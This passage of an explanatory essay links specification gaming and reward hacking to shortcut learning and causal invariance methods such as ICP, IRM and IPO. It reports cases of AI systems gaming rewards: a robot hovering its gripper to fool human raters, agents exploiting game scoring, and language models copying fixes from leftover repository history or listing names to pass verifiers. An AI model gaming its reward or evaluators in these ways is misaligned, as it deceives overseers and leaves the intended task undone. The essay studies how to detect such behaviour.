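# Specification exploits as reliance on spurious features: what causal invariance and shortcut learning can and cannot show

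## What an exploit is, and what it has to do with shortcuts

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal terms of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer wanted. This definition comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, who had by then collected around 60 examples. The post deals mostly with reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a number (the reward) and gradually learns to favour the actions that lead to more reward.

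In one of their examples, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. Stacking is fairly difficult, and the agent instead learned to turn the red block upside down, which also raises its bottom face.

The height of that face is the *specified reward*, the score people use to train or judge a system. A person can write this reward by hand, a model can learn it from data, or a checking program (a verifier) can compute it. The *intended objective* is what the designer wanted the reward to measure, in this case a red block resting on a blue one. An *exploit* is a strategy that earns the specified reward through a flaw in the environment or the scorer without achieving the intended objective.

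The flaw can lie in the reward or in the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand accounts, includes examples of both. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course. An agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, circled there indefinitely, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the reward was fine, since the seekers earned it by finding the hiders, but the physics let an agent propel itself while standing on a box. The seekers learned to ride boxes over to the hiders' shelter. Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary between the two kinds of flaw is fuzzy. They think the boat would probably not have learned to go in circles without the lagoon, even with the same rule for points.

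Many writers say "reward hacking" where DeepMind says "specification gaming". An online essay, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, argues that the phrase covers two things. The first is training that reinforces a strategy the developers would have preferred not to reward. The second is a model cheating on a task that a user has set it in words, which may happen even if no faulty reward ever reinforced the cheating. Both can be exploits in the sense above, as long as there is a score and the method of computing it is flawed.

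The scorer can also be a person. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained agents without writing a reward function. They showed a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a neural network to predict reward from these answers, and trained the agent on the network's predictions while collecting more comparisons.

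OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, "so that it only appeared to be grasping it". The evaluators had a single viewpoint and could not judge depth. OpenAI added thick white lines as a depth cue and reported that this addressed the problem, but the post has no figures for how often the robot grasped anything before or after the change.

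### Why a high score settles nothing

Before the white lines were added, a hovering hand and a grasping hand could win the same approval. Automatic scorers have the same problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that many evaluators of language models discard the intermediate steps, so a model that reasons rigorously to the correct answer gets the same mark as one that guesses it and makes up the reasoning. Training then strengthens either habit. In programming tasks, according to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), training reinforces behaviour that satisfies the reward but violates the intent behind it, just as it would reinforce a real solution.

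People can be slow to notice an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Klissarov and others in which an agent playing NetHack, a dungeon game, had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. The reward function checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. Earlier methods often failed to reach the Oracle, so the new agent's 40 percent success rate looked like a breakthrough until the researchers watched it play. It was staying on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees every monster change shape at random from one step to the next, and a nearby monster often ended up looking like the Oracle.

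Strange behavior isn't necessarily an exploit either. In 2016, in its second game against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move so unconventional that players thought the operator might have made a mistake, as David Silver of DeepMind recalls in the same collection. The move, now known as Move 37, turned out to be brilliant. It was as unexpected as the flipped Lego block, but nobody calls it an exploit, because in Go the score and the objective are the same.

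Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 and the flipped block on one spectrum and write that they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart. On their account, the two ends differ in how correct the specification was. That is surely right, but it is little help to someone who does not yet know whether the specification is correct. An exploit is a fault only if somebody wants the blocks stacked. For a researcher who only wants to compare learning algorithms, they point out, it is a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to satisfy the reward function.

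### Changing the setting

One proposal is to change the setting and check whether the system still succeeds. The tester can remove or alter the suspected flaw while leaving the task as it was, which produces a *patched environment*, or vary something that should make no difference to a system that is really doing the task. For example, a hand that grasps should keep the evaluators' approval when they can judge depth or when the camera moves to the side, but a hand that hovers should lose it.

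OpenAI's white lines were a patch of this sort, though they were meant as a repair. People who build programming environments now patch them routinely. They take a public code repository as it stood before a bug fix, ask a model to write the fix, and reward it if the result passes hidden tests. If the repository still contains its later history, the model can look up the fix. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that a model did this with one version-control command on a task from Django, a web framework, and copied finished code from leftover build files on another task. The developers removed the revealing history, the build files, the installed copies of the target projects and the parallel source folders, none of which a model needs if it can write the code itself.

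*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the other kind of change. A model sees descriptions of trains and must state the rule that determines which ones go east, such as that trains with a red car do. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead, and a verifier that checked only whether each train was labelled correctly accepted the list. If the trains are renamed but keep their colours, the rule still works but the list fails.

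Helff and colleagues hold the answer fixed and score it under both sets of names, so a failure shows that the answer depended on those names. Developers who patch an environment usually retrain the agent, so its strategy may change too. The hide-and-seek game, for example, at first had no outer boundary, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers fenced in the field and continued training. The agents adapted, and the seekers later discovered box surfing. A high score after retraining is very weak evidence about the old strategy, because it may come from a new exploit.

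Choosing what to change is hard. Before the surfing began, the hiders had learned to wedge blocks into narrow passages and lock them there, which was the kind of ingenuity the researchers hoped for. Removing the blocks would make this strategy fail too, but that wouldn't make barricading an exploit, because the blocks are part of the game. The tester has to know in advance which parts of the setting belong to the task and which are accidental, and that requires already knowing a good deal about the intended objective.

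### Shortcuts in predictors

Researchers who study predictors, models that map an input such as an image to a label, have used tests of this kind for years. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many of the results under the name *shortcut learning*. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change, revealing a mismatch with the intended rule. For example, an image classifier recognises cows on grass but fails when they appear elsewhere. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

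Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate shortcut learning with a simple three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, its performance dropped to random guessing, because it had learned where the stars appeared rather than what they looked like.

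They fit this result into a taxonomy of decision rules with four levels, each inside the one before:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones, such as answering "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel. Every image does.
2. Rules that get the training images right. Some of these overfit, which means that they fail on fresh images from the very same source.
3. Rules that also pass a test on fresh images from the same distribution (an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed"). Shortcuts get this far.
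4. The intended rule, which goes on working when the test images differ systematically from the training images (an out-of-distribution, or o.o.d., test).

At least three rules for telling stars from moons pass the i.i.d. test. A model can classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars. Pixel counting fails an o.o.d. test with shapes of random size. But the location rule passes if the stars stay in their usual corners, so a rule can pass one o.o.d. test and still be a shortcut.

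Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". People looking at the pictures expect shape, but the training images fit all three rules, and the authors say a network cannot infer from them which one its designers meant. They add that a convolutional network, which scans the whole picture with the same small filters, would have avoided the location shortcut by design. The choice of architecture can therefore decide which rule a model learns from the same data. Their advice on designing o.o.d. tests also depends on what people intend, since a good test needs a well-defined intended solution, which a test on white noise, for example, lacks. The changed images show what a rule relies on, but a person has to decide whether relying on it is a mistake.

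### Spurious and invariant features

Statisticians define this in a way that depends less on the observer's judgment. They compare several *environments*, which are settings that each have their own data distribution or, for an agent, their own dynamics. A feature is *invariant* if its relation to the target (the thing to predict) is the same in every environment considered, and *spurious* if that relation changes between environments.

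*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) formalizes the idea in a simple model. The label is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. The invariant features cluster around the label multiplied by a fixed vector. The other features cluster around the label multiplied by a vector that differs between environments, so a value that points to +1 in one environment may point to −1 in another. The learner sees only a mixture of the two kinds of features. Methods such as invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimization try to recover the invariant part using the differences between environments.

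In the stars-and-moons data, shape is invariant and location is spurious, but only because there is a second set of images. In the first set, location and shape predict the category equally well, so someone who had only that set would have no grounds for calling either spurious.

Rosenfeld and colleagues speak of "environmental" rather than "spurious" features because, in recent work, "spurious" had come to mean any feature that correlates with the label without causing it. That definition is too broad. For example, a fever does not cause an infection, but their correlation is not spurious, because the infection causes the fever. A doctor can rely on it as long as it holds from one hospital to the next. It is easy to make the same mistake with exploits, where writers often have in mind features that go along with a high score but do not bring about success at the task. Whether that relation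 changes between environments is a separate question.

Much of the literature already treats exploits and shortcuts as one phenomenon. Geirhos and colleagues include reward hacking among their examples of shortcuts and mention a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) defines reward hacking as the use of shortcuts that meet a task's formal requirements but violate its intended objective. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies the term "shortcut learning" to the errors in learned reward models that lead to reward hacking. Yet some exploits, unlike reliance on the location of a star, still work when the layout changes. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2021 NetHack competition in which many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points, without progressing towards the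 goal of the game. NetHack generates new dungeons for each game, so this strategy had already survived many changes of layout. Some would also say that the hovering hand really did cause the approval it received. These cases raise the questions of whether an exploit is a shortcut and whether a test for one also works for the other.

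## How invariance methods tell causes from correlates

Whether the test for shortcuts also works for exploits depends on how it works for predictors, where it relies on the difference between causes and effects. A doctor could estimate the severity of an infection from the patient's temperature, which is an effect of the infection, or from how much of the germ the patient was exposed to, which is a cause. If the doctor moves to a hospital with worse thermometers, a given exposure still indicates the same severity, but a given temperature reading doesn't. Invariance methods use such differences to identify which variables are causes.

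### Why causes keep their relation to the target

A *structural causal model*, or structural equation model, has one equation for each variable in a system. The equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and some random noise. If exposure is X1, severity is Y and temperature is X2, a very simple model of the infection is:

- X1 ← noise
- Y ← X1 + noise
- X2 ← Y + noise

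The arrows mean that the equations work in one direction only. Exposure changes severity, but changing the temperature reading doesn't.

An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. A nurse who writes down 37 degrees for every patient is intervening on X2. A manager who buys cheap thermometers is also intervening on X2, because the thermometers increase the noise in that equation. Neither intervention changes how ill the patients are.

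Suppose an outbreak raises many people's exposure, which is an intervention on X1. Severity rises too, but its distribution among people with any particular exposure stays the same, because the equation for Y and its noise are unchanged. An intervention on X2 doesn't affect Y at all. The distribution of the target, given its direct causes, therefore stays the same when other variables change, as long as nobody intervenes on the target itself. Economists were discussing this property in the 1940s under the name "autonomy".

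The relation between severity and temperature is much less stable. It changes with the quality of the thermometers and the range of exposures. Where exposures vary a lot, a high reading is more likely to come from a severe infection and less likely to be a measurement error.

Even a real cause can lose its relation to the target if it is indirect. Having a sick relative increases a person's exposure and therefore the severity of their infection, but if the family starts wearing masks, having a sick relative predicts severity less well.

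### Invariant causal prediction

Statisticians have long known that, in causal models, the direct causes always have a stable relation to the target. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) used this property to look for causes by looking for stable relations, a method called invariant causal prediction (ICP). They presented the paper to the Royal Statistical Society in May 2016, and the society's journal published it that year as *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*.

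ICP needs data on the same variables from at least two environments, and works as follows:

1. List every subset of the variables that might predict the target, including the empty set.
2. For each subset, test whether its relation to the target is the same in all environments. In the main, linear version, this means that a regression has the same coefficients everywhere and that its errors have the same distribution. Reject the subset if the differences are too large to be chance.
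3. Return the variables that appear in every subset that passed.

Peters and colleagues propose two tests for the second step. The faster one fits a single regression to all the data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each environment as in the rest.

For example, suppose two hospitals collect data on the infection. In both of them, severity equals exposure plus noise with a variance of 1, and temperature equals severity plus measurement noise (with suitable units for everything). In the first hospital, exposure and the measurement noise both have a variance of 1. In the second, both have a variance of 4, because its patients are more varied and its thermometers are worse. With unlimited data, the regressions would come out like this:

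| Variables used to predict severity | Weights in hospital 1 | Weights in hospital 2 | Error variance in hospital 1 | Error variance in hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 5 |
| Exposure (X1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature (X2) | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 2.22 |
| Both | 0.5 on X1, 0.5 on X2 | 0.8 on X1, 0.2 on X2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Only exposure has the same weight and error variance in both hospitals, so it is the only subset that passes, and ICP returns X1.

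As the last row shows, adding temperature to exposure reduces the error in each hospital. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), minimises the average error on the pooled data, so it would use both variables. With equal amounts of data from the two hospitals, it would put a weight of 0.71 on exposure and 0.29 on temperature, and it would predict better than exposure alone in both. But in a third hospital, where the measurement noise had a variance of 100, the error variance of this rule would be about 8.7, while that of exposure alone would still be 1.

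### When several subsets pass

The result depends on what differs between the hospitals. If exposure has a variance of 1 in both and only the thermometers differ, temperature still fails, with weights of 0.67 and 0.33, and so does the pair. Exposure passes as before. But severity now has a variance of 2 in both hospitals, so the empty set passes as well. The empty set and {X1} have no variables in common, so ICP returns none.

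ICP's result is compatible with exposure having an effect, because it means only that these data don't rule out a model in which severity has no causes among the measured variables. Changing a variable that the target affects can show that the variable isn't a cause of the target, but it can't identify the real causes. In this example, ICP can identify them only if the exposures change as well.

If instead the thermometers are equally good and only the exposures differ, exposure alone passes, and so does exposure together with temperature. The relation of severity to the pair is stable because the equation for temperature has not changed. An invariant relation can therefore include an effect of the target, so ICP takes the intersection of the passing subsets instead of picking one. Here the intersection correctly contains only exposure.

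With data from a single environment, the empty set passes trivially, so ICP identifies no causes. Adding environments can only add to the causes that the data identify. Peters and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with Gaussian noise, an intervention on each variable other than the target is enough to identify all the target's direct causes, provided that each intervention shifts the variable's average or changes its noise. In some models, a single intervention on the right cause is enough.

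### The guarantee and what it assumes

If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5 percent of the time, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every variable ICP returns is a direct cause. The true set of direct causes is one of the subsets ICP tests, and its relation to the target is stable, so it passes with a probability of at least 95 percent. When it passes, the intersection of the passing subsets can contain only direct causes. Testing more subsets doesn't weaken this guarantee, because a subset that passes by accident can't add variables to the intersection.

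The guarantee only limits false discoveries, so a method that always returned the empty set would also satisfy it. Peters and colleagues ran simulations in 100 settings, each with a different kind of randomly generated linear model. ICP kept its rate of false selections at or below the intended 5 percent, while the rate of every other method reached 40 percent or more in some settings. But ICP was the best method for finding exactly the right set in only 23 of the 100 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a competing method.

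The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Nobody may intervene on the target, so its equation and noise must be the same in every environment. In the basic version, no hidden variable may affect both the target and its direct causes, as unrecorded age would if it influenced both exposure and severity. The statistical tests must suit the data. How the researcher divides the data into environments must not depend on the target or its effects, so one can't treat feverish and non-feverish patients as two environments. However, the researcher doesn't have to know which variables changed between environments, or why.

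ICP's first assumption is easier to check in gene experiments than in studies of specification exploits. A biologist usually knows whether an experiment deleted the gene whose activity is the target. A developer who repairs a flawed scorer changes the equation for the reward, so if the reward is the target, the repair violates the assumption.

When an assumption fails, even the true causes will most likely look unstable. If every other subset fails too, ICP again returns nothing, so an empty answer can mean either that too many subsets passed or that none did. A researcher can tell which from the list of subsets that passed. It is worse if the true causes fail and some other subset passes. Peters and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the variables ICP returns are then still causes of the target, though possibly indirect ones.

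One test of invariant causal prediction (ICP) used measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The ordinary samples were one environment and the deletion strains were the other. When ICP concluded that gene A affected gene B, the researchers could check this against the strain without gene A, which they had left out of the analysis. ICP found eight significant pairs, and six were correct. Random guessing would have been right 9.2 percent of the time, and no other method tested got more than two of its top eight pairs right.

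Six out of eight is impressive, but the researchers had set the significance level so that, if the assumptions held, there would be at most a 1 percent chance of even one mistake. The two mistakes therefore suggest that an assumption failed, unless the check itself was wrong. Peters and colleagues note that there may be hidden variables or nonlinear effects, and that the check for each pair relies on a single measurement. The result was also sensitive to the threshold for how well the best subset had to fit. With a looser threshold, ICP found 21 pairs, and only nine were correct.

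Environments can also come from observational data. Peters and colleagues divided 4,739 American pupils into those who lived within 10 miles of a four-year college and those who lived further away, and looked for the causes of getting a degree. Of 8,192 subsets of the recorded attributes, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only two attributes had a clear effect in all of these: the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree. The result seems plausible, but there was no way to check it.

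### Invariant risk minimization

ICP selects from a list of variables, which doesn't work well for images. Even a small photo has thousands of pixels, which form too many subsets to test. The relevant variables, such as the shape of a cow, also depend on combinations of pixels rather than on any single pixel.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed learning such combinations. They divide a predictor into two parts: a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. ERM chooses both parts to make the average error as small as possible. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) adds a condition:

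- Choose Φ and w to minimise the total error over the training environments,
- subject to w being the best possible classifier for the features Φ in every one of those environments.

Checking the condition means solving another minimisation problem in each environment, so the overall problem has two levels. In the original hospital example, if Φ passes on only the temperature, the best weight is 0.67 in one hospital and 0.56 in the other, so no single weight w is best in both. If Φ passes on only the exposure, a weight of 1 is best in both.

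Simpler ways of using several environments don't achieve this. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that minimising the error in the worst training environment, instead of the average, amounts to ERM with different weights for the environments, so the model would still use temperature. Some methods for adapting a model to new data look for features that have the same distribution everywhere. In the example, this would throw out exposure, because the second hospital's patients have a wider range of exposures. Only the relation between the features and the target has to stay the same.

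For the usual measures of error, IRM's condition means that the average value of the target, given the features, is the same in every environment. ICP is stricter because it also requires the errors to have the same spread. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with the same chain from X1 to Y to X2, in which the noise in Y has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. ICP rejects even the true cause because of this difference, while IRM accepts it. Because X2 measures Y very precisely, ERM puts more than 90 percent of the weight on it and very little on the cause.

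The two methods also differ when several relations are stable. ICP keeps only the variables those relations share, while IRM picks the relation with the smallest error. If the hospitals differ only in their thermometers, IRM does better, because among linear rules it picks exposure, while ICP returns nothing. If the hospitals differ only in their patients' exposures, using both variables is stable and more accurate than using exposure alone, so IRM keeps temperature and will fail in a hospital with bad thermometers. Unlike ICP, IRM gives no indication that the data did not settle which variables are causes.

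### The gradient penalty

The two-level problem is too hard to solve directly for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation called IRMv1. They fix the classifier at w = 1, which makes Φ the whole predictor, and replace the strict condition with a penalty:

- Choose Φ to minimise the sum, over the training environments, of (error of Φ) + λ × (slope of the error with respect to w, at w = 1)².

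The slope is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 wouldn't reduce the error. For example, suppose a model predicts severity as 0.6 times temperature. Scaling its predictions up by 11 percent would reduce the error in the first hospital, and scaling them down by about 7 percent would reduce it in the second. Neither slope is zero, so the penalty is positive in both hospitals. The penalty is zero in both for a model that predicts severity from exposure with a weight of 1. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts, and when λ is zero, IRMv1 is the same as ERM.

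The slope does not jump when the model stops using X2, but the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment does. Arjovsky and colleagues tried using this distance as the penalty in their example and found that it pushes training in the wrong direction. If the representation shrinks X2 almost to zero, the best classifier can multiply it back up by a huge number. The penalty therefore grows as the model gets close to ignoring X2 and falls to zero only when the model ignores it completely.

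But the slope only shows whether rescaling would help, and a more complicated classifier might still predict better from the same features. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) trace some of IRM's failures to this gap, and Rosenfeld and colleagues find other failures.

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on artificial data from three environments, with ten causes and ten effects of the target. In some versions they added hidden variables, or mixed the causes and effects so that no input was purely one or the other. IRM's estimates of the weights were usually orders of magnitude more accurate than ERM's. ICP rejected most of the variables, including real causes, and therefore made large errors on the causes and small ones on the effects.

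### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues' second experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The model has to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They flipped a random 25 percent of the labels, so even a model that read every digit correctly would match the label only 75 percent of the time. Then they coloured each image red or green according to its final label, but gave some images the opposite colour. They did this to 20 percent of the images in the first training environment, 10 percent in the second and 90 percent in the test environment. As a result, the colour that usually went with the label "high" in training usually went with "low" in the test.

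This is the hospital example again, with the digit in place of exposure, the label in place of severity and the colour in place of temperature. The label depends on the digit, and the colour depends on the label. In training, the colour is the better clue, since it is right 80 or 90 percent of the time. The accuracies, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
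|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM relied on colour and did far worse than chance when the colours switched. IRM's training accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was within about 6 points of that of a model trained without colour, even though IRM was trained on no images from the test environment. The difference between 80 and 90 percent in training was enough for IRM to mostly discard colour.

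Kamath and colleagues reduce the task to two inputs, one for the digit and one for the colour, each +1 or −1, so that they can calculate the ideal solutions exactly. When the digit is +1 and the colour is −1, ERM predicts −0.31, which has the same sign as the colour. IRM predicts 0.5 whenever the digit is +1, regardless of the colour. When the colours switch, ERM is wrong 90 percent of the time, and its squared error is worse than that of a model that always predicts zero. IRM's error is the same as in training.

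In practice, IRMv1 is harder to train than the calculation suggests. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the experiment, came close to the published results, with accuracy above 70 percent in training and above 60 percent in the test, but only after a search through many settings. The results could vary a lot with the random seed. If the penalty was weighted too heavily, the network gave the same output for every image, and its accuracy stayed at 50 percent. The penalty is zero for such an output because a constant can be perfectly stable.

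The experiment also depended on the researchers making the colour more reliable in one training environment than in the other. If the exceptions had been 10 percent in both, the colour would have had a stable relation to the label, and nothing in the training data would have led IRM to drop it. Mixing data from different sources causes the same problem. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the original digits came from different groups of writers under different conditions, but that the makers of MNIST shuffled them to make the training and test sets alike. Shuffling removes the information an invariance method needs about what varies from writer to writer.

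The direction of causation was also clear in this experiment because the researchers wrote the rules, but people disagree about it for real images. *Invariant Risk Minimization* ends with a dialogue between two fictional students. One cites the view that a handwritten digit is an effect of its label, since the writer thought of a number and then drew it. The other replies that in most datasets people looked at the images and then labelled them, so the image causes the label. If the second student is right, the relation between image and label should be much the same everywhere, which could explain why ERM often works so well. A reward based on human approval has a similar structure, because the evaluator watches the clip before judging it.

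The students also wonder whether one could treat reinforcement learning episodes as environments and train an agent to rely on "the invariant part of behaviour leading to reward".

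## The view that an exploit is a spurious feature

If the behaviour that leads to reward has an invariant part, exploits are good candidates for the rest. The argument is short:

1. An exploit earns the specified reward because of an incidental fact about the simulator or the scorer.
2. Such facts vary between environments, or a tester can make them vary, while the task stays the same.
3. So the success of an exploit varies with these facts, and the success of a strategy that does the task does not.

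Geirhos and colleagues tell a story about laboratory rats that fits this view well. The rats learned to navigate a maze, apparently by telling apart slightly different colours on its walls. This surprised the researchers, because rats have very poor colour vision. In fact the rats were smelling the paint, and when the researchers controlled for smell, the ability disappeared.

Exploits rely on incidental facts almost by definition, since a flaw in a scorer is not part of the task. The view depends mainly on the claim that these facts vary between environments, and there are good reasons to believe it. Programmers who write a second physics simulator will try to reproduce the way boxes slide and fall, but they have no reason to reproduce the first simulator's bugs, and the real world has none of those bugs. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, suggest treating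 simulation and reality as two environments and looking for behaviour that is invariant across them.

On this view, the tester also has an easier task than writing a correct reward. Someone who would struggle to write a formula for grasping can easily see that moving the camera doesn't change what grasping is.

Several works on exploits share this view. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the most common form of reward hacking amplifies superficial traits that go with high scores but have no causal connection to success at the task. Helff and colleagues apply the view with their renamed trains, and Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) apply it with the "evaluator stress tests" mentioned in the title of the latest version of their paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. *DynaCF* (2026) applies Geirhos and colleagues' notion of a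 shortcut to learned reward models.

Geirhos and colleagues discuss agents only briefly. They write that a reward function should measure how close a system is to solving the problem, but all too often it contains unexpected shortcuts. They also see shortcut learning in the "reality gap" in robotics, where a robot does worse in the real world than in simulation because it has adapted to specific details of the simulation. Varying the colours, sizes, textures and lighting during training helps a lot.

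The reality gap fits the argument better than the other example, the program that paused Tetris. Pausing works at any speed and with blocks of any colour. It stops working only if somebody changes the pause button or the scoring, so a tester who varied what roboticists usually vary would never catch the exploit.

### Matching the terms

An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions from its observations. To apply the test for shortcuts to a policy, one has to find a counterpart for each of the terms used for predictors:

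| Term | For a predictor | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An image or a set of measurements | What the agent observes at each step |
| Target | The label | The specified reward, as a stand-in for the intended objective |
| Feature | Something computed from the input, such as the colour of a digit | Something the policy's success depends on, whether or not the agent observes it |
| Environment | The data from one source, such as a hospital | One version of the simulator and scorer, possibly patched |
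| Robust | Predictions stay accurate in new environments | The policy keeps earning the specified reward in new environments |

The match is worst for the target. A digit's label is, apart from some noise, what the model should predict. The specified reward is only a proxy for the intended objective, and an exploit is a case where the two diverge. Listing the intended objective as the target in the table would fix the mismatch, but a tester who could measure that objective directly wouldn't need to change the environment.

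Robustness is therefore less reassuring in an agent than in a predictor. A robust classifier keeps giving correct answers, but a policy can be robust because it keeps getting reward through an exploit.

Agents also influence their own data. A classifier's mistake has no effect on the next image, but an agent that turns left sees different things from one that turns right. If an agent gets different rewards in two environments, it may be because it behaved differently in them.

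### What the agent sees and what its success depends on

The word "feature" can mean something the policy observes, like the smell of the paint, or a circumstance that the policy's success depends on but that it never observes. Suppose a simulator miscalculates the force when a robot's foot sinks slightly into the floor, and the robot learns to stamp in a way that throws it forward. The robot observes the angles of its joints but not the error in the force calculation.

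To detect exploits, a tester has to consider hidden circumstances as well as observed features. A robot that walks properly also needs its joint angles, so its designers can't get rid of the stamping by removing an input. The contact bug is the same at every step, so no amount of data from that simulator will reveal a correlation between the bug and the reward. In the hospital example, temperature varies from patient to patient, but the quality of the thermometers is a property of the whole hospital. A contact bug is likewise part of what makes one environment different from another, so a tester can see its effect only by using a second environment.

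Most invariance theory, including invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimization, is about observed features, and research on agents has largely followed it. For example, the doctoral thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) divides the state behind an agent's observations into a causal component and a spurious one. One of its tests is a simulated running task with one camera angle in each of two training environments and a new angle in the evaluation. Moving the camera changes the images the agent receives, but not the physics of running.

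### Invariant Policy Optimization

Sonar and colleagues' method, Invariant Policy Optimization (IPO), is invariant risk minimization with actions in place of labels. It replaces the classifier with an action-predictor, which turns features into actions. It maximises the total reward over the training environments, on condition that the action-predictor is the best possible one for the features in each environment.

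The best way to act, given the features, stays invariant. "Best" means earning the most reward, and IPO takes the specified reward as correct.

To approximate a solution, the method trains a separate policy for each training environment, and the agent acts on the average of these policies. The policies are updated in turn, each to increase the average policy's reward in its own environment while the others stay fixed. If the updates reach a point where no policy can increase that reward by changing alone, the average is an invariant policy, under mild technical conditions.

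One experiment varies an observed feature, the colour of a key. An agent in a small grid has to fetch the key, open a door and reach a goal. It trains with red and green keys and is then tested with grey ones. The experiment compares IPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method, applied to the pooled environments. Both earn an average reward of 0.94 with red and green keys. With grey keys, PPO earns 0.80 and IPO 0.85. The gap is small compared with the variation between PPO's ten training runs, which have a standard deviation of 0.12, but IPO's results are much more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

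In another experiment, the agent has to steer a simple mathematical system while ignoring 1,000 irrelevant numbers, which differ between environments. Lower cost is better, and a controller that knows the true state achieves 32.1. With two training environments, the simpler version of IPO has a cost of 78.8 in a new environment, and ordinary gradient descent has a cost of 97.7. With ten, the costs are 43.2 and 68.8. However, ordinary training with a two-layer policy reaches 51.4, so an invariance method isn't needed for much of the improvement.

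In the experiment closest to exploit detection, a simulated robot with a hook learns to open doors. It observes the position and velocity of its gripper and the position of the handle, but not the friction in the hinge. It trains on doors with a friction of 0 or 0.1 and is tested on doors with a friction of 1.1 to 1.5. At 1.1, PPO opens 96.6 percent of the doors and IPO opens 99.0 percent. At 1.5, PPO opens 78.2 percent and IPO opens 81.0 percent, but the standard deviations are about 13 points over five runs, so that difference is little evidence that IPO is better.

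How the robots opened the doors is more informative. In three of five runs, PPO learned to use the outside of the hook, which works when the hinge moves freely but less reliably when it is stiff. It learned to hook the handle in one run and mixed the two methods in the fifth. IPO learned to hook the handle in all five. Varying a circumstance the agent never observed therefore seems to have changed its strategy, although five runs is a small sample.

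But using the outside of the hook is a legitimate strategy, not an exploit, because the door really opens. Its success still varies between environments, which contradicts the last step of the argument. One could reply that a stiffer hinge changes the task by making it harder, but then the tester first has to decide what belongs to the task, as with the hiders' blocks.

IPO would also have trouble with a patched environment. Sonar and colleagues require the training environments to differ in ways that leave the best actions unchanged. If a developer makes a second version of CoastRunners in which the targets in the lagoon don't reappear, circling earns the most in the original and finishing the race presumably earns the most in the patched version. A policy that circles wherever it can see targets reappearing and races elsewhere would be the best in both, unlike one that always races. IPO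 would therefore favour a policy that keeps the exploit.

### Invariant policies and hidden causes

Sonar and colleagues leave guarantees for new environments to future work. In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) prove some such guarantees for the contextual bandit, a simpler problem in which the agent observes a situation, takes one action and receives one reward. They are mainly interested in settings such as medicine, where the situation is a patient and the action is a treatment.

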